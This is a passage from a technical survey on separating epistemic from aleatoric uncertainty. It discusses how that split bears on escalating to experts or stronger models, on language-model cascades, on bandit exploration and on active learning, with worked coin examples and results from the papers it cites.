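If the two inputs are equally common, this policy has an average loss of 0.225. A policy that uses only the confidence, which is 0.60 for both, has to treat them alike, and its best option is to abstain on both, for a loss of 0.30. The split therefore reduces the average loss by 0.075. If the abstention penalty is 0.15 or less, the split makes no difference, because abstaining on both inputs is best anyway. The reduction peaks at 0.083 when the penalty is 0.315. Above 0.40, abstaining is never worthwhile, and the reduction is the 0.04 calculated earlier for a perfect fallback.

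A human expert doesn't usually know the true probabilities. Peale and colleagues extend their result to any fallback whose expected loss is a known function of those probabilities, and they model an expert's opinion as a random draw from the true distribution of labels. Suppose two labels have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Someone who always picks the more likely label is wrong 38% of the time, but an expert whose opinion is a random draw is wrong 47% of the time ($1 - 0.62^2 - 0.38^2$). Asking one expert about an ambiguous case can therefore be worse than keeping the weak model's answer, even if the expert charges nothing. This assumes the expert sees only what the model sees. A doctor who can examine the patient as well as the scan may remove some of the loss that was irreducible for the model.

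### Estimating the two losses from repeated labels

Ordinary calibration is enough to estimate the total loss, but not to split it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If half the coins in a bag are fair, a quarter always land heads and a quarter always land tails, a forecast of 0.5 for every coin is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show how many coins are worth checking.

*Higher-order calibration*, which Peale and colleagues take from Ahdritz and colleagues, fills this gap. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all inputs to which it assigns the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. For the bag, the calibrated output is that half the coins have a 0.5 chance of heads, a quarter never land heads, and a quarter always do.

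Checking this requires several labels per input. Flipping each coin once gives about half heads whether the bag holds fair coins, trick coins or both. If each coin is flipped twice, the two flips differ for half of the fair coins and none of the trick coins. If they differ for 25% of all the coins, that is a sign that half the coins are fair, assuming there are only these two kinds. The equivalent for images or sentences is to have several people label each item independently, but few datasets include such labels.

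Peale and colleagues estimate irreducible and reducible loss with a procedure called bin-and-estimate. They set aside a calibration set with several labels per input and sort it into bins by predicted class and by ten levels of confidence. Within each bin, they treat the average label of each input as its true distribution and compute the average of each loss. A new input gets the averages of its bin, and the policy picks the action with the lowest total of estimated loss and any fee or penalty. An optional step replaces the weak model's prediction with the average label of the bin, which calibrates the prediction in the ordinary sense. The fee, the penalty and the loss function enter only when the policy chooses an action, so changing the fee or penalty requires no retraining.

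They also prove that if no single loss exceeds $B$ and the predicted distributions are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true ones, the policy costs on average at most $B\epsilon$ more than the best policy based on the weak model's prediction. The bound holds with the same estimates for every fee, every penalty and every loss function under which the true probabilities are the best forecast.

This guarantee compares the procedure with policies that see only the weak model's prediction, which limits what the split can add. When inputs are binned by predicted class and confidence, all inputs in a bin get the same estimates. These estimates record what each level of confidence has meant in the past and add no new information about the individual input. The procedure can therefore improve on a policy that misreads the confidence, for example by assuming that the least confident inputs always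 gain most from escalation, but not on one that already makes the best use of class and confidence.

The loss from choosing one action per bin depends on how much the reducible loss varies within the bin. If the only choices are to predict or escalate, Peale and colleagues show that using the best single action for a bin, instead of the best action for each input, raises the average loss by at most half the mean absolute deviation of the reducible loss. This average includes the penalty for escalating. The bag of coins reaches this bound. Under zero-one loss, the reducible loss is 0 for a fair coin and 0.5 for a trick coin, so its mean and mean absolute deviation are both 0.25, and the bound is 0.125. The labels on the coins reduced the average loss by exactly that amount when the penalty for a practice flip was 0.25. Finer confidence bins wouldn't achieve any of this reduction, because every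 coin has a confidence of 0.5. Only another feature, such as the coin's weight, could separate the two kinds. In one of Peale and colleagues' artificial problems, ten bins based on the input itself led to better decisions than 30 bins based on the model's predictions.

The estimates are also biased when each input has few labels. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy computed from five flips averages only 0.83 bits. The missing 0.17 bits then count as reducible loss, so ambiguous inputs look more worth escalating than they are. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction for small numbers of labels but used the plain averages in their experiments.

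### Where the split helped

The clearest gain was on synthetic data with one numerical input and two classes, where the true probability of a class oscillated as the input changed. Peale and colleagues trained the weak model on 10,000 examples, calibrated it on 5,000 inputs with 100 labels each, and tested it on 500,000 more. Each method chose which inputs to escalate, and they plotted the remaining loss against the share escalated. Ranking inputs by estimated reducible loss was clearly better than ranking them by total uncertainty, even though the weak model was well calibrated, because many of the inputs that the total-uncertainty ranking escalated were ambiguous for any predictor.

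On a second synthetic problem, the advantage almost disappeared, even though the noise also varied a lot between inputs. The weak model predicted values near 0.5 where the true probability swung rapidly between 0 and 1, so total uncertainty was highest where escalation helped most.

They then used three real datasets with several labels per item: CIFAR-10H, SNLI and ChaosNLI. SNLI and ChaosNLI consist of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has five labels per pair and ChaosNLI has 100. The weak models were 87% accurate on CIFAR-10H and 85% accurate on SNLI, and the stronger predictor was the distribution of the human labels.

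With the weak models as trained, separate uncertainty estimates did much better than total uncertainty. After Peale and colleagues calibrated the models on the same bins, the advantage largely disappeared, and most methods came close to the best result any policy could reach with those bins. They conclude that most of the improvement came from correcting miscalibration. Researchers who compared the separate estimates only with an uncalibrated confidence score would have credited the separation with a gain that ordinary calibration also provides.

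Irreducible loss varied considerably within these datasets, so they suspect that either training or the choice of bins makes it rise and fall with total loss. Paplhám and colleagues' results favour the first explanation for CIFAR-10H, because they found an almost perfect correlation between total loss and regret without using bins.

Peale and colleagues also tested a policy that could predict, escalate or abstain. On SNLI, they fixed the escalation penalty at 0.05 and varied the abstention penalty from 0.1 to 0.8. The three-action policy had a lower loss than both a policy that could only predict or escalate and one that could only predict or abstain. The researchers describe its loss as effectively tracing the lower of those two policies' curves.

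This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. Both baselines use the same estimates as the full method and differ only in having fewer actions, and a policy with accurate loss estimates can't do worse when it gains an option. If the full policy mostly follows the lower of the two baseline curves, someone who knows the penalty could do about as well by choosing the better baseline. The comparison lacks a three-action policy that uses only a calibrated estimate of total uncertainty.

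A policy with two cutoffs on a single score can be optimal. Suppose that half of every input's expected loss is reducible. With an escalation fee of 0.05 and an abstention penalty of 0.30, the best policy predicts when the total expected loss is below 0.10, escalates when it is between 0.10 and 0.50, and abstains above that. Separate estimates can improve these decisions only if inputs with the same total have different shares of reducible loss, and the calibrated results on SNLI suggest that these shares differ little from bin to bin.

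### When the stronger model also makes mistakes

A real fallback has reducible loss of its own. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the reducible losses of the weak and the strong model on an input, escalation lowers the expected loss by

$$(A + E_1) - (A + E_2) = E_1 - E_2$$

The irreducible part still cancels, but the weak model's epistemic uncertainty is no longer enough to decide whether to escalate. A small language model may have a large $E_1$ on a question about an obscure village. An ideal predictor could remove that uncertainty, but the larger model may not have been trained on any text about the village either.

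In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the best deferral rule for a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and the rule decides whether to call a more expensive one. The best rule calls the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the call. Ranking inputs by the first model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by this gap if the gap is largest where the first model is least likely to be right. This holds, for example, if the second model is right equally often on every kind of input.

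It fails in a case like this one:

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's chance of being right | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Large model's chance of being right | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gain from escalating | 0 | 0.25 |

A confidence rule escalates the first question before the second and gains nothing from it, although both confidence scores are perfectly accurate.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations that produce such cases, one of which is when the second model is a specialist. They trained a small network on all of ImageNet and a larger one on all the dog images plus a varying share of the other images. When the larger network had seen every image, adding its confidence to the escalation rule made little difference. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, it was good mainly at dogs, and confidence-based escalation wasted calls by sending it images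 of cars and furniture.

The second situation is label noise, which is the aleatoric case. The training images for 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 were given random labels. Both networks then did no better than chance on those classes, but the small one was also least confident there, so the confidence rule kept escalating images that neither network could classify. The third situation is a change in the data. The networks were trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images for some classes and 50 for the others, then tested on equal numbers of each. The larger network handled the rare classes better, and the small network's confidence didn't fully reflect this advantage.

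In all three situations, a learned rule achieved higher accuracy than confidence for the same number of calls over a large range of budgets. The rule was a small neural network that used the first model's class probabilities to predict how much the second model would improve the answer. These probabilities contain more information than the highest one alone, but they come from a single prediction and involve no epistemic estimate. The gain came from taking the second model into account. Without label noise, shift or a specialist, confidence was highly competitive. In one specialist experiment, with 8% of the non-dog images, the learned rule overfitted its training data even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

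### Language-model cascades

Recent work on language-model cascades mostly compares single scores with each other and seldom separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It does show how well a single score can work, and how often a score that detects errors also identifies the ones a larger model would fix.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) reports a case well suited to a confidence score. A 4-billion-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model extracted camera settings and equipment from 75,000 search queries in a photo-management system. The score was the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Kotte converted it into an error probability with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. This reduced the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. The cascade reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the large model alone, and cost 31%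 less than using the large model for every query.

The large model was almost as accurate on the escalated queries (0.928) as on all queries (0.932). This nearly meets the condition under which confidence is enough, so a separate epistemic estimate would have added little.

The size of the saving is less certain. For an escalated query, Kotte's cost formula counts only the large model's run, although the small model has to run first to produce the score. The reported costs imply that 53% of the queries were escalated. Adding the small model's run for these queries raises the relative cost from 2.08 to about 2.61, compared with 3.02 for the large model alone, a saving of about 13%. Kotte reports a cost of 2.18 for a baseline that thresholds the raw token gap. Since isotonic regression preserves the order of the scores apart from ties, the difference between 2.08 and 2.18 can hardly come from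 a better ranking, but it may come from how the two methods set their thresholds.

A harder test is whether a score adds information beyond the apparent difficulty of the question. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) examined semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers of the small model. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A formula based on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 0.839 and 0.830 without calling any model.

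On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, semantic entropy did much better than difficulty, measured as the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. A real system wouldn't have that solution. The table gives the AUROC for a small model (1 billion parameters) and a large one (12 billion).

| Score | Small model is wrong | Small model is wrong and large model is right |
|---|---|---|
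| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| Difficulty | 0.649 | 0.522 |

Every score except the token probabilities was much worse at finding the errors that escalation would fix. The small model got 63% of the problems wrong, and the large model also failed on about two thirds of those. The hardest problems are therefore poor candidates for escalation, and the difficulty score ranks them first.

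Ranking problems by entropy was still useful. When Pishehvar and colleagues escalated the 56% of problems with the highest entropy, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the large model. But if cost is proportional to model size, ten samples from the small model plus these escalations cost 39% more than calling the large model every time. With five samples, some settings were cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity, the researchers gave up comparing scores because neither model had the required knowledge.

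Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the problem of shared difficulty as a formula. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracies of the small and the large model. Let $\mathrm{AUROC}_1$ and $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ measure how well the small model's score separates right from wrong answers of each model. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

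$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac12\big) \;-\; \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big(\mathrm{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac12\big)$$

Suppose the small model has an accuracy of 0.5, the large model has an accuracy of 0.8, and the score predicts whether the small model's answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.8. If the score contains no information about whether the large model's answers are correct, the average gain is 7.5 percentage points. If it also predicts that with an AUROC of 0.8, the average gain is 2.7 points.

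Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that always predicted the small model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only that model's correctness, escalating by score beat random escalation by 3.2 to 5.7 points on five benchmarks. As Bouchard shifted more of the signal towards difficulty that all models shared, the gain fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points. Some of this shared difficulty is presumably ambiguity, which an aleatoric estimate could flag. The rest is knowledge or skill that the larger model also lacks, and no decomposition of the small model's uncertainty can identify it.

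With real scores and a pool of eight models, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Bouchard compared scores computed from token probabilities with scores trained on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the question and answer. The table gives the gains.

| Benchmark | Best of five token-probability scores | Embedding score trained to predict correctness | Embedding score trained to predict benefit of escalation |
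|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

The last two columns use the same inputs and differ mainly in what the score was trained to predict. Predicting the benefit of escalation instead of the correctness of the answer added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks, which supports Jitkrittum and colleagues' theory. But a simple token-probability score was best on two benchmarks and at most 0.7 points behind on the others, although picking the best of five after the fact overstates its performance.

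A score computed from a model's internals can add information that confidence lacks. *EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a fast classifier that scores a fixed list of answers in one pass and can escalate to a language model that reasons step by step. Some of the classifier's attention heads match each possible answer to the evidence in the text. The classifier then combines these matches with a general preference for some answers, which can outweigh a short but decisive clause, such as one revoking a permission. The score used alongside confidence measures how far the heads' matches differ from the final answer.

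With 20% of questions escalated, this method answered 98.3% of 481 computer-generated audit questions correctly, compared with 95.8% for the ordinary confidence margin and 98.5% for escalating everything. Part of the gain came from sometimes adopting the heads' answer without escalating. On the first half of these questions, better escalation alone raised accuracy from 95.4% to 97.1%, and adopting the heads' answers raised it further to 98.3%. On six public datasets, the method gained 1.6 to 2.8 points where errors tended to come from overlooked evidence, and roughly tied with confidence where they tended to come from faulty reasoning.

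The score detects one kind of mistake that the slower model can often correct. It is not the epistemic part of a decomposition, although its name stands for "epistemic arbitration". On the audit questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the margin was better at detecting errors in the validation data, while their score was better at ranking questions in the test data by how much escalation would help. On a dataset of phishing emails, the "stronger" model was right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the fast one, and escalating by confidence lowered accuracy to 74.8%.

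A system can also escalate by having the same model reason at length before it answers. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly, then switched on reasoning if confidence was low. This reduced the use of reasoning by 25–30% at similar accuracy, but no single confidence score was reliable across models. For GPT-OSS-20B, scores based on token probabilities beat switching at random, while asking the model how confident it was often did worse than random. For Qwen3-32B, the best score was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, none of the four scores consistently beat random switching. Because reliability varies so much by model, it's worth finding a score that works for the model at hand before trying to split it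 into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

### Escalating single steps of an agent

An agent that acts in several steps can call a stronger model for only some of them. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReDAct* on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and MiniGrid, a set of small mazes. At each step, a small language model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the proposal's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the agent would call the large model about five times per episode.

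They compared three scores computed from the small model's token probabilities. In a preliminary test on 2,411 steps, a language model judged which steps were mistakes. The scores detected these mistakes better when computed on the proposed action (AUROC 0.68 to 0.71) than on the reasoning before it (0.60 to 0.68). Perplexity, which is high when the tokens were improbable on average, gave the best results in the full experiments. The table shows results from 400 ALFWorld episodes with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

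| Policy | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Escalation at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Escalation by perplexity | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model only | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Escalating about 15% of the steps therefore matched the large model at roughly a third of its cost. But random escalation achieved about 70% of the improvement. The remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the uncertainty in the two success rates, whose standard deviations are 2.6 and 1.1 points. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based escalation did better than random escalation for every combination of models and tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

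Perplexity-based escalation cost more than random escalation partly because the small model tended to become uncertain late in an ALFWorld episode. By then it had gone down a wrong path, and the prompt contained a long history. An earlier warning would make escalation cheaper and could prevent the mistake.

High perplexity can also mean that several actions are equally good. An agent looking for a cup may be evenly split between two cupboards, and a larger model can't choose any better without more information. A separate epistemic estimate might avoid calling the larger model in such cases, but Piatrashyn and colleagues compared only single scores.

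## Exploring and choosing what to learn next

Many agents make the same kind of decision repeatedly and can use the outcome of one choice to improve the next. A recommendation system, for example, learns from what its users click on. Such an agent may benefit from taking an action that looks no better than the others, or even slightly worse, if it will learn something useful from the outcome. This can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, since even an agent that has seen many flips of a fair coin can't predict the next one.

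Suppose a player earns 1 for every heads and chooses in each of ten rounds between the fair coin and the trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails. In a single round, the coins are equally good. Over ten rounds, the best plan is to flip the trick coin first. If it lands heads, the player keeps flipping it and earns 10. If it lands tails, the player switches to the fair coin and earns 4.5 on average from the other nine rounds. This plan earns 7.25 on average, compared with 5 for always flipping the fair coin. With $M$ rounds, the gain is $(M-1)/4$. A player who has only a confidence score of 0.5 for each coin has no reason to start with the trick coin.

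### Predicting several outcomes together

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband et al., 2021) describes this difference without referring to hypotheses or model parameters. It distinguishes *marginal* predictions, which give the probabilities of one outcome, from *joint* predictions, which give the probabilities of combinations of several outcomes. The two coins have the same marginal predictions but different joint predictions, which is why ten heads in a row are about 500 times as likely with the trick coin.

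The coins differ in the probabilities they give to two flips taken together. The fair coin gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25, while the trick coin gives 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a second heads after a first is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the trick coin. A joint prediction therefore shows what the agent would learn from the first flip. If seeing one outcome would change the prediction of the next, some of the uncertainty is epistemic.

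Marginal predictions can also mislead an agent that decides only once, if the result depends on several outcomes. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films and succeeds if the user likes at least one. The user has one of two tastes, each equally likely. Film A almost always pleases the first type of user and film B the second, but neither pleases the other type. Film C pleases the first type with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.5, and film D does the reverse. If the user's type is unknown, the chance of pleasing the user is about 0.62 for C or D and 0.5 for A or B. A service that treated these outcomes as independent would estimate its chance of success at 0.85 with C and D and 0.75 with A and B. It would therefore recommend C and D, even though the true chances are 0.87 with C and D and almost 1 with A and B.

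The main example is a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among $K$ options ("arms") in which the agent sees only the payoff of the arm it picks. All but one of the arms pay 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The remaining arm pays either always or never, with equal probability. The best policy tries that arm first, but every arm has the same marginal prediction. An agent that has only these predictions must pick at random, and with 100 arms it takes 100 rounds on average to find the informative one.

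They also prove that good joint predictions are enough. Regret in a bandit is the expected payoff an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. For arms that pay 0 or 1, they show that a version of Thompson sampling, a method explained below, has a regret over $T$ rounds of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of rounds the agent predicts together, and $\epsilon$ is the average error of those joint predictions in nats. The result holds on average over the possible environments, even if the payoff probabilities of different arms are related. It assumes the predictions are this accurate in every round. The agent must also be able to infer the payoff probabilities from simulated outcomes, which requires the right prior and can take a lot of computation.

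The first term grows more slowly than $T$, so its average per round shrinks towards zero. The other two terms add a fixed loss per round. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 0.034 per round, but keeping the second below 0.1 per round requires joint predictions over more than 5,000 rounds. Regret can't exceed 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative unless $\tau$ is greater than $K^2/2$, which is 50 rounds for ten arms. The theorem therefore proves that joint predictions can be sufficient but gives little guidance on how many outcomes a practical agent has to predict together.

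Joint predictions can also contain information that an epistemic score for each option leaves out. Suppose one trick coin has two heads and another has two tails, but nobody knows which is which. Each coin has an epistemic uncertainty of 1 bit, as it would if the coins were unrelated. But a single flip of either coin identifies both, and only a joint prediction over the two coins shows this. So when options are related, separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates for each one may still not be enough to choose what to learn next.

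### Thompson sampling and the noisy option

In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs with the outcome. In the bandit with one informative arm, that arm always gives a reward under half of the hypotheses, so the agent tries it with probability 0.5 in each round until it learns whether the arm does so. That takes two rounds on average, however many arms there are.

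This works only if the agent draws a hypothesis. Drawing a simulated payoff for each arm instead would mix the aleatoric uncertainty back in. Every arm would then come up 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the draws would no longer distinguish the informative arm.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, another family of methods, score each option by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty. If the bonus uses total uncertainty, the agent can get stuck on a noisy option. Suppose it has tried two options 98 times each, and the first paid 1 on 79 tries and the second on 59, with 0 on the rest. The coin formula gives forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6, so the variances are 0.16 and 0.24. If the bonus is five times the variance, the scores are 1.6 and 1.8, and the agent chooses the second option even though its expected payoff is lower.

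| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Score with total variance | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| Score with epistemic variance | 0.808 | 0.612 |

With total variance, the agent picks the second option. Whatever that option pays, its forecast moves by less than 0.01, so its total variance stays near 0.24 and its score near 1.80. The first option's score doesn't change because the agent hasn't tried it, so the agent picks the second option again in the next round. If the second option does pay 60% of the time, further tries only confirm the forecast, and the agent keeps losing 0.2 per round on average. With epistemic variance, both bonuses are close to zero after 98 tries, so the agent picks the better option.

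The total-variance score for a forecast $m$ is $m + 5m(1-m)$, which is highest at $m = 0.6$. An agent with this bonus therefore seeks the option whose chance of reward is closest to 60%.

Jayasekera and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a language model that estimated the rewards from the history of earlier rounds. The best of the five buttons gave a reward 20 percentage points more often than the other four. The table gives the average regret per round and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half. UCB1 is a standard rule whose bonus depends on how often the agent has tried each option, and the greedy rule has no bonus.

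| Bonus | Best pays 60%, others 40% | Best pays 70%, others 50% | Best pays 80%, others 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × total variance | 0.100 (30%) | 0.035 (10%) | 0.076 (30%) |
| 2 × epistemic variance | 0.087 (0%) | 0.068 (0%) | 0.050 (0%) |
| 5 × total variance | 0.100 (70%) | 0.158 (80%) | 0.151 (70%) |
| 5 × epistemic variance | 0.124 (0%) | 0.105 (0%) | 0.092 (0%) |
| UCB1 | 0.094 (0%) | 0.094 (0%) | 0.094 (0%) |
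| None (greedy) | 0.101 (46%) | 0.092 (40%) | 0.085 (37%) |

The last column fits the calculation above. With a weight of 5, the total-variance bonus favours the buttons that pay 60% of the time, which are the wrong ones. With a weight of 2, it favours a 75% chance of paying and does much less harm.

In the first column, the agent abandoned the best button in 70% of runs, even though a weight of 5 should favour it. This looks like a second kind of failure. Total variance doesn't reflect how often the agent has tried an option, so if the best button does badly in the first few rounds, nothing brings the agent back to it. The greedy rule fails for the same reason.

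Epistemic variance mainly helped the agent avoid very bad runs. In the worst 30% of runs, regret was between 0.092 and 0.152 with epistemic variance and between 0.195 and 0.199 with total variance. A regret of 0.2 would mean the agent never pressed the best button. Average regret was lower with epistemic variance in only four of the six comparisons. Each setting also seems to have had few runs, since the shares for the language model are all multiples of 10%.

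UCB1 did about as well as epistemic variance overall, using only a count of how often each option had been tried to estimate uncertainty. With five separate buttons, that count is already a good epistemic estimate. A model's estimate is more useful when an agent rarely sees the same option twice, as when each user or article is new, because the agent can't rely on counts.

Sequence models, which predict the next outcome from the earlier ones, can also produce an epistemic estimate from joint predictions. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model generate long series of future outcomes, feeding each outcome back in before it predicts the next, and then compare the averages of the series. Every long series for the fair coin averages about 0.5, while each series for the trick coin averages either 0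 or 1, and that spread is the epistemic uncertainty. Policies based on these long simulations consistently outperformed those based on the next outcome alone, in bandits and in choosing data to label.

Mittal and colleagues trained their models for this purpose on controlled synthetic problems. General-purpose language models may be less suitable, since Jayasekera and colleagues point out that these models' predictions stop behaving like a Bayesian learner's over long simulated series. When the same researchers tried a related method, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended heavily on which statistical model they fitted to the simulated data.

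### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested whether common methods make good joint predictions. They generated two-class problems from random neural networks, so the true probabilities were known, and trained seven kinds of agent on between 1 and 1,000 examples. They measured how far each agent's predictions were from the truth, both for one label at a time and for ten labels together.

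| Agent | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The agents perform almost equally well when predicting one label, but their performance differs widely when predicting ten together. A single network treats the labels as independent, so its loss for ten is roughly ten times its loss for one. The ordinary ensemble and dropout, the two most common sources of epistemic estimates, did barely better than the single network.

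Prior functions improved exploration with ensembles. Each member gets an additional network with fixed random weights, and its prediction is the sum of the fixed and trained parts. Near the training data, the trained part learns to cancel the fixed one. Elsewhere it doesn't, so the members' predictions differ. Prior functions helped most when training data were scarce, which is also when exploration matters most.

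Osband and colleagues then used the agents for Thompson sampling in a bandit with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, over 50,000 rounds. They left out stochastic gradient MCMC, which approximates Bayesian inference most closely but would have taken several orders of magnitude too much computation. An agent's total regret correlated strongly with its loss for ten labels and not significantly with its loss for one. The second result is limited evidence because the agents' one-label losses were so similar that they could hardly have explained any difference in regret, but it does confirm that accurate single predictions don't guarantee good exploration. The labels came from the same kind of network that the agents used, which is an easy case, but the pattern held when the researchers varied the width and activation function of the label-generating networks.

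A large ensemble may not be the most efficient remedy. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) add a small network, the *epinet*, to an existing one. The epinet receives the main network's internal features and a random vector, and each new vector produces a different plausible prediction. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for individual images barely changed, so a benchmark that checks only accuracy and calibration would have shown almost no benefit. The comparison measured predictions, not the decisions an agent would base on them.

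### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, a model has many unlabelled inputs and a budget for labelling a few of them. Its decision policy picks the inputs whose labels should improve it most. A common score for this is BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

This is the mutual information from the standard decomposition, so BALD ranks inputs by the usual epistemic estimate. It also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the model's parameters $\theta$ once the label is known, so it seems a natural choice for choosing which data to label. *BALD-SAM* (2026) is a recent example that uses it to decide where in an image a person should give the next hint to a program that outlines objects.

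Learning about the parameters is not the same as making better predictions, however. *Expected error reduction* measures the second directly:

$$\text{EER}(x) = L(D) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, L\big(D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)$$

Here $L(D)$ is the expected loss, calculated from the model's own predictions, on the inputs it will face in use after training on data $D$. For each candidate input, the policy computes the loss after updating the model on each possible label, then averages these losses by how likely each label is. Suppose there are two unrelated trick coins, and 90% of future flips will use the first. BALD gives both coins a score of 1 bit. Under logarithmic loss, expected error reduction is 0.9 bits per future flip for the first coin and 0.1 for the second.

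With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, doing this calculation exactly would mean updating the model 100,000 times to choose one input to label, so practical methods approximate it. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) shows that several known scores are special cases of the same calculation, with different losses and different quantities to learn about. Under logarithmic loss, learning about the model's parameters gives BALD, and learning about its predictions on future inputs gives expected predictive information gain. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) found that the latter led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models, because BALD tends to choose inputs of little relevance to the task.

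*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on separating the two uncertainties for active learning. The network receives an extra random input for every example to represent noise, and its weights are also uncertain. Varying the random input while holding the weights fixed gives the aleatoric part, and the mutual information between the outcome and the weights gives the epistemic part. In one task, where the amount of noise changed with the input, choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing them by total uncertainty. The two methods performed almost equally well in another task, where the outcomes fell into two separate groups and total and epistemic uncertainty behaved alike.

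This success depended on fitting the model well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that networks of this type can reproduce their training data accurately and still divide the uncertainty wrongly. The data alone don't determine how much variation the model should attribute to the noise input and how much to the weights. A common approximate training method divided it very differently from a slower reference method.

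Newer comparisons on real images are less favourable to epistemic scores. In the *probly* benchmark, total uncertainty did at least as well. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for outlining organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. They trained more than 7,500 networks on four datasets with three labelling budgets each, and compared eight ways of choosing which small blocks of a scan an expert should label. Predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty, performed best overall, ahead of the BALD variants.

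That advantage may partly reflect how Lüth and colleagues measured annotation effort. They counted blocks of equal size, but outlining three organs in a block takes far more work than marking it as empty, and they note that the blocks chosen by entropy probably took the most work. No method reliably beat picking blocks at random while ensuring that a certain share contained something to outline. For this task, knowing where the organs are seems to have helped about as much as any uncertainty estimate.

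In contrast, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which BALD led to better models than predictive entropy, even though entropy was the better estimate of how much the model's uncertainty would fall in the long run. The paper suggests that BALD is useful because it estimates how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, and active learning proceeds one label or one small batch at a time.

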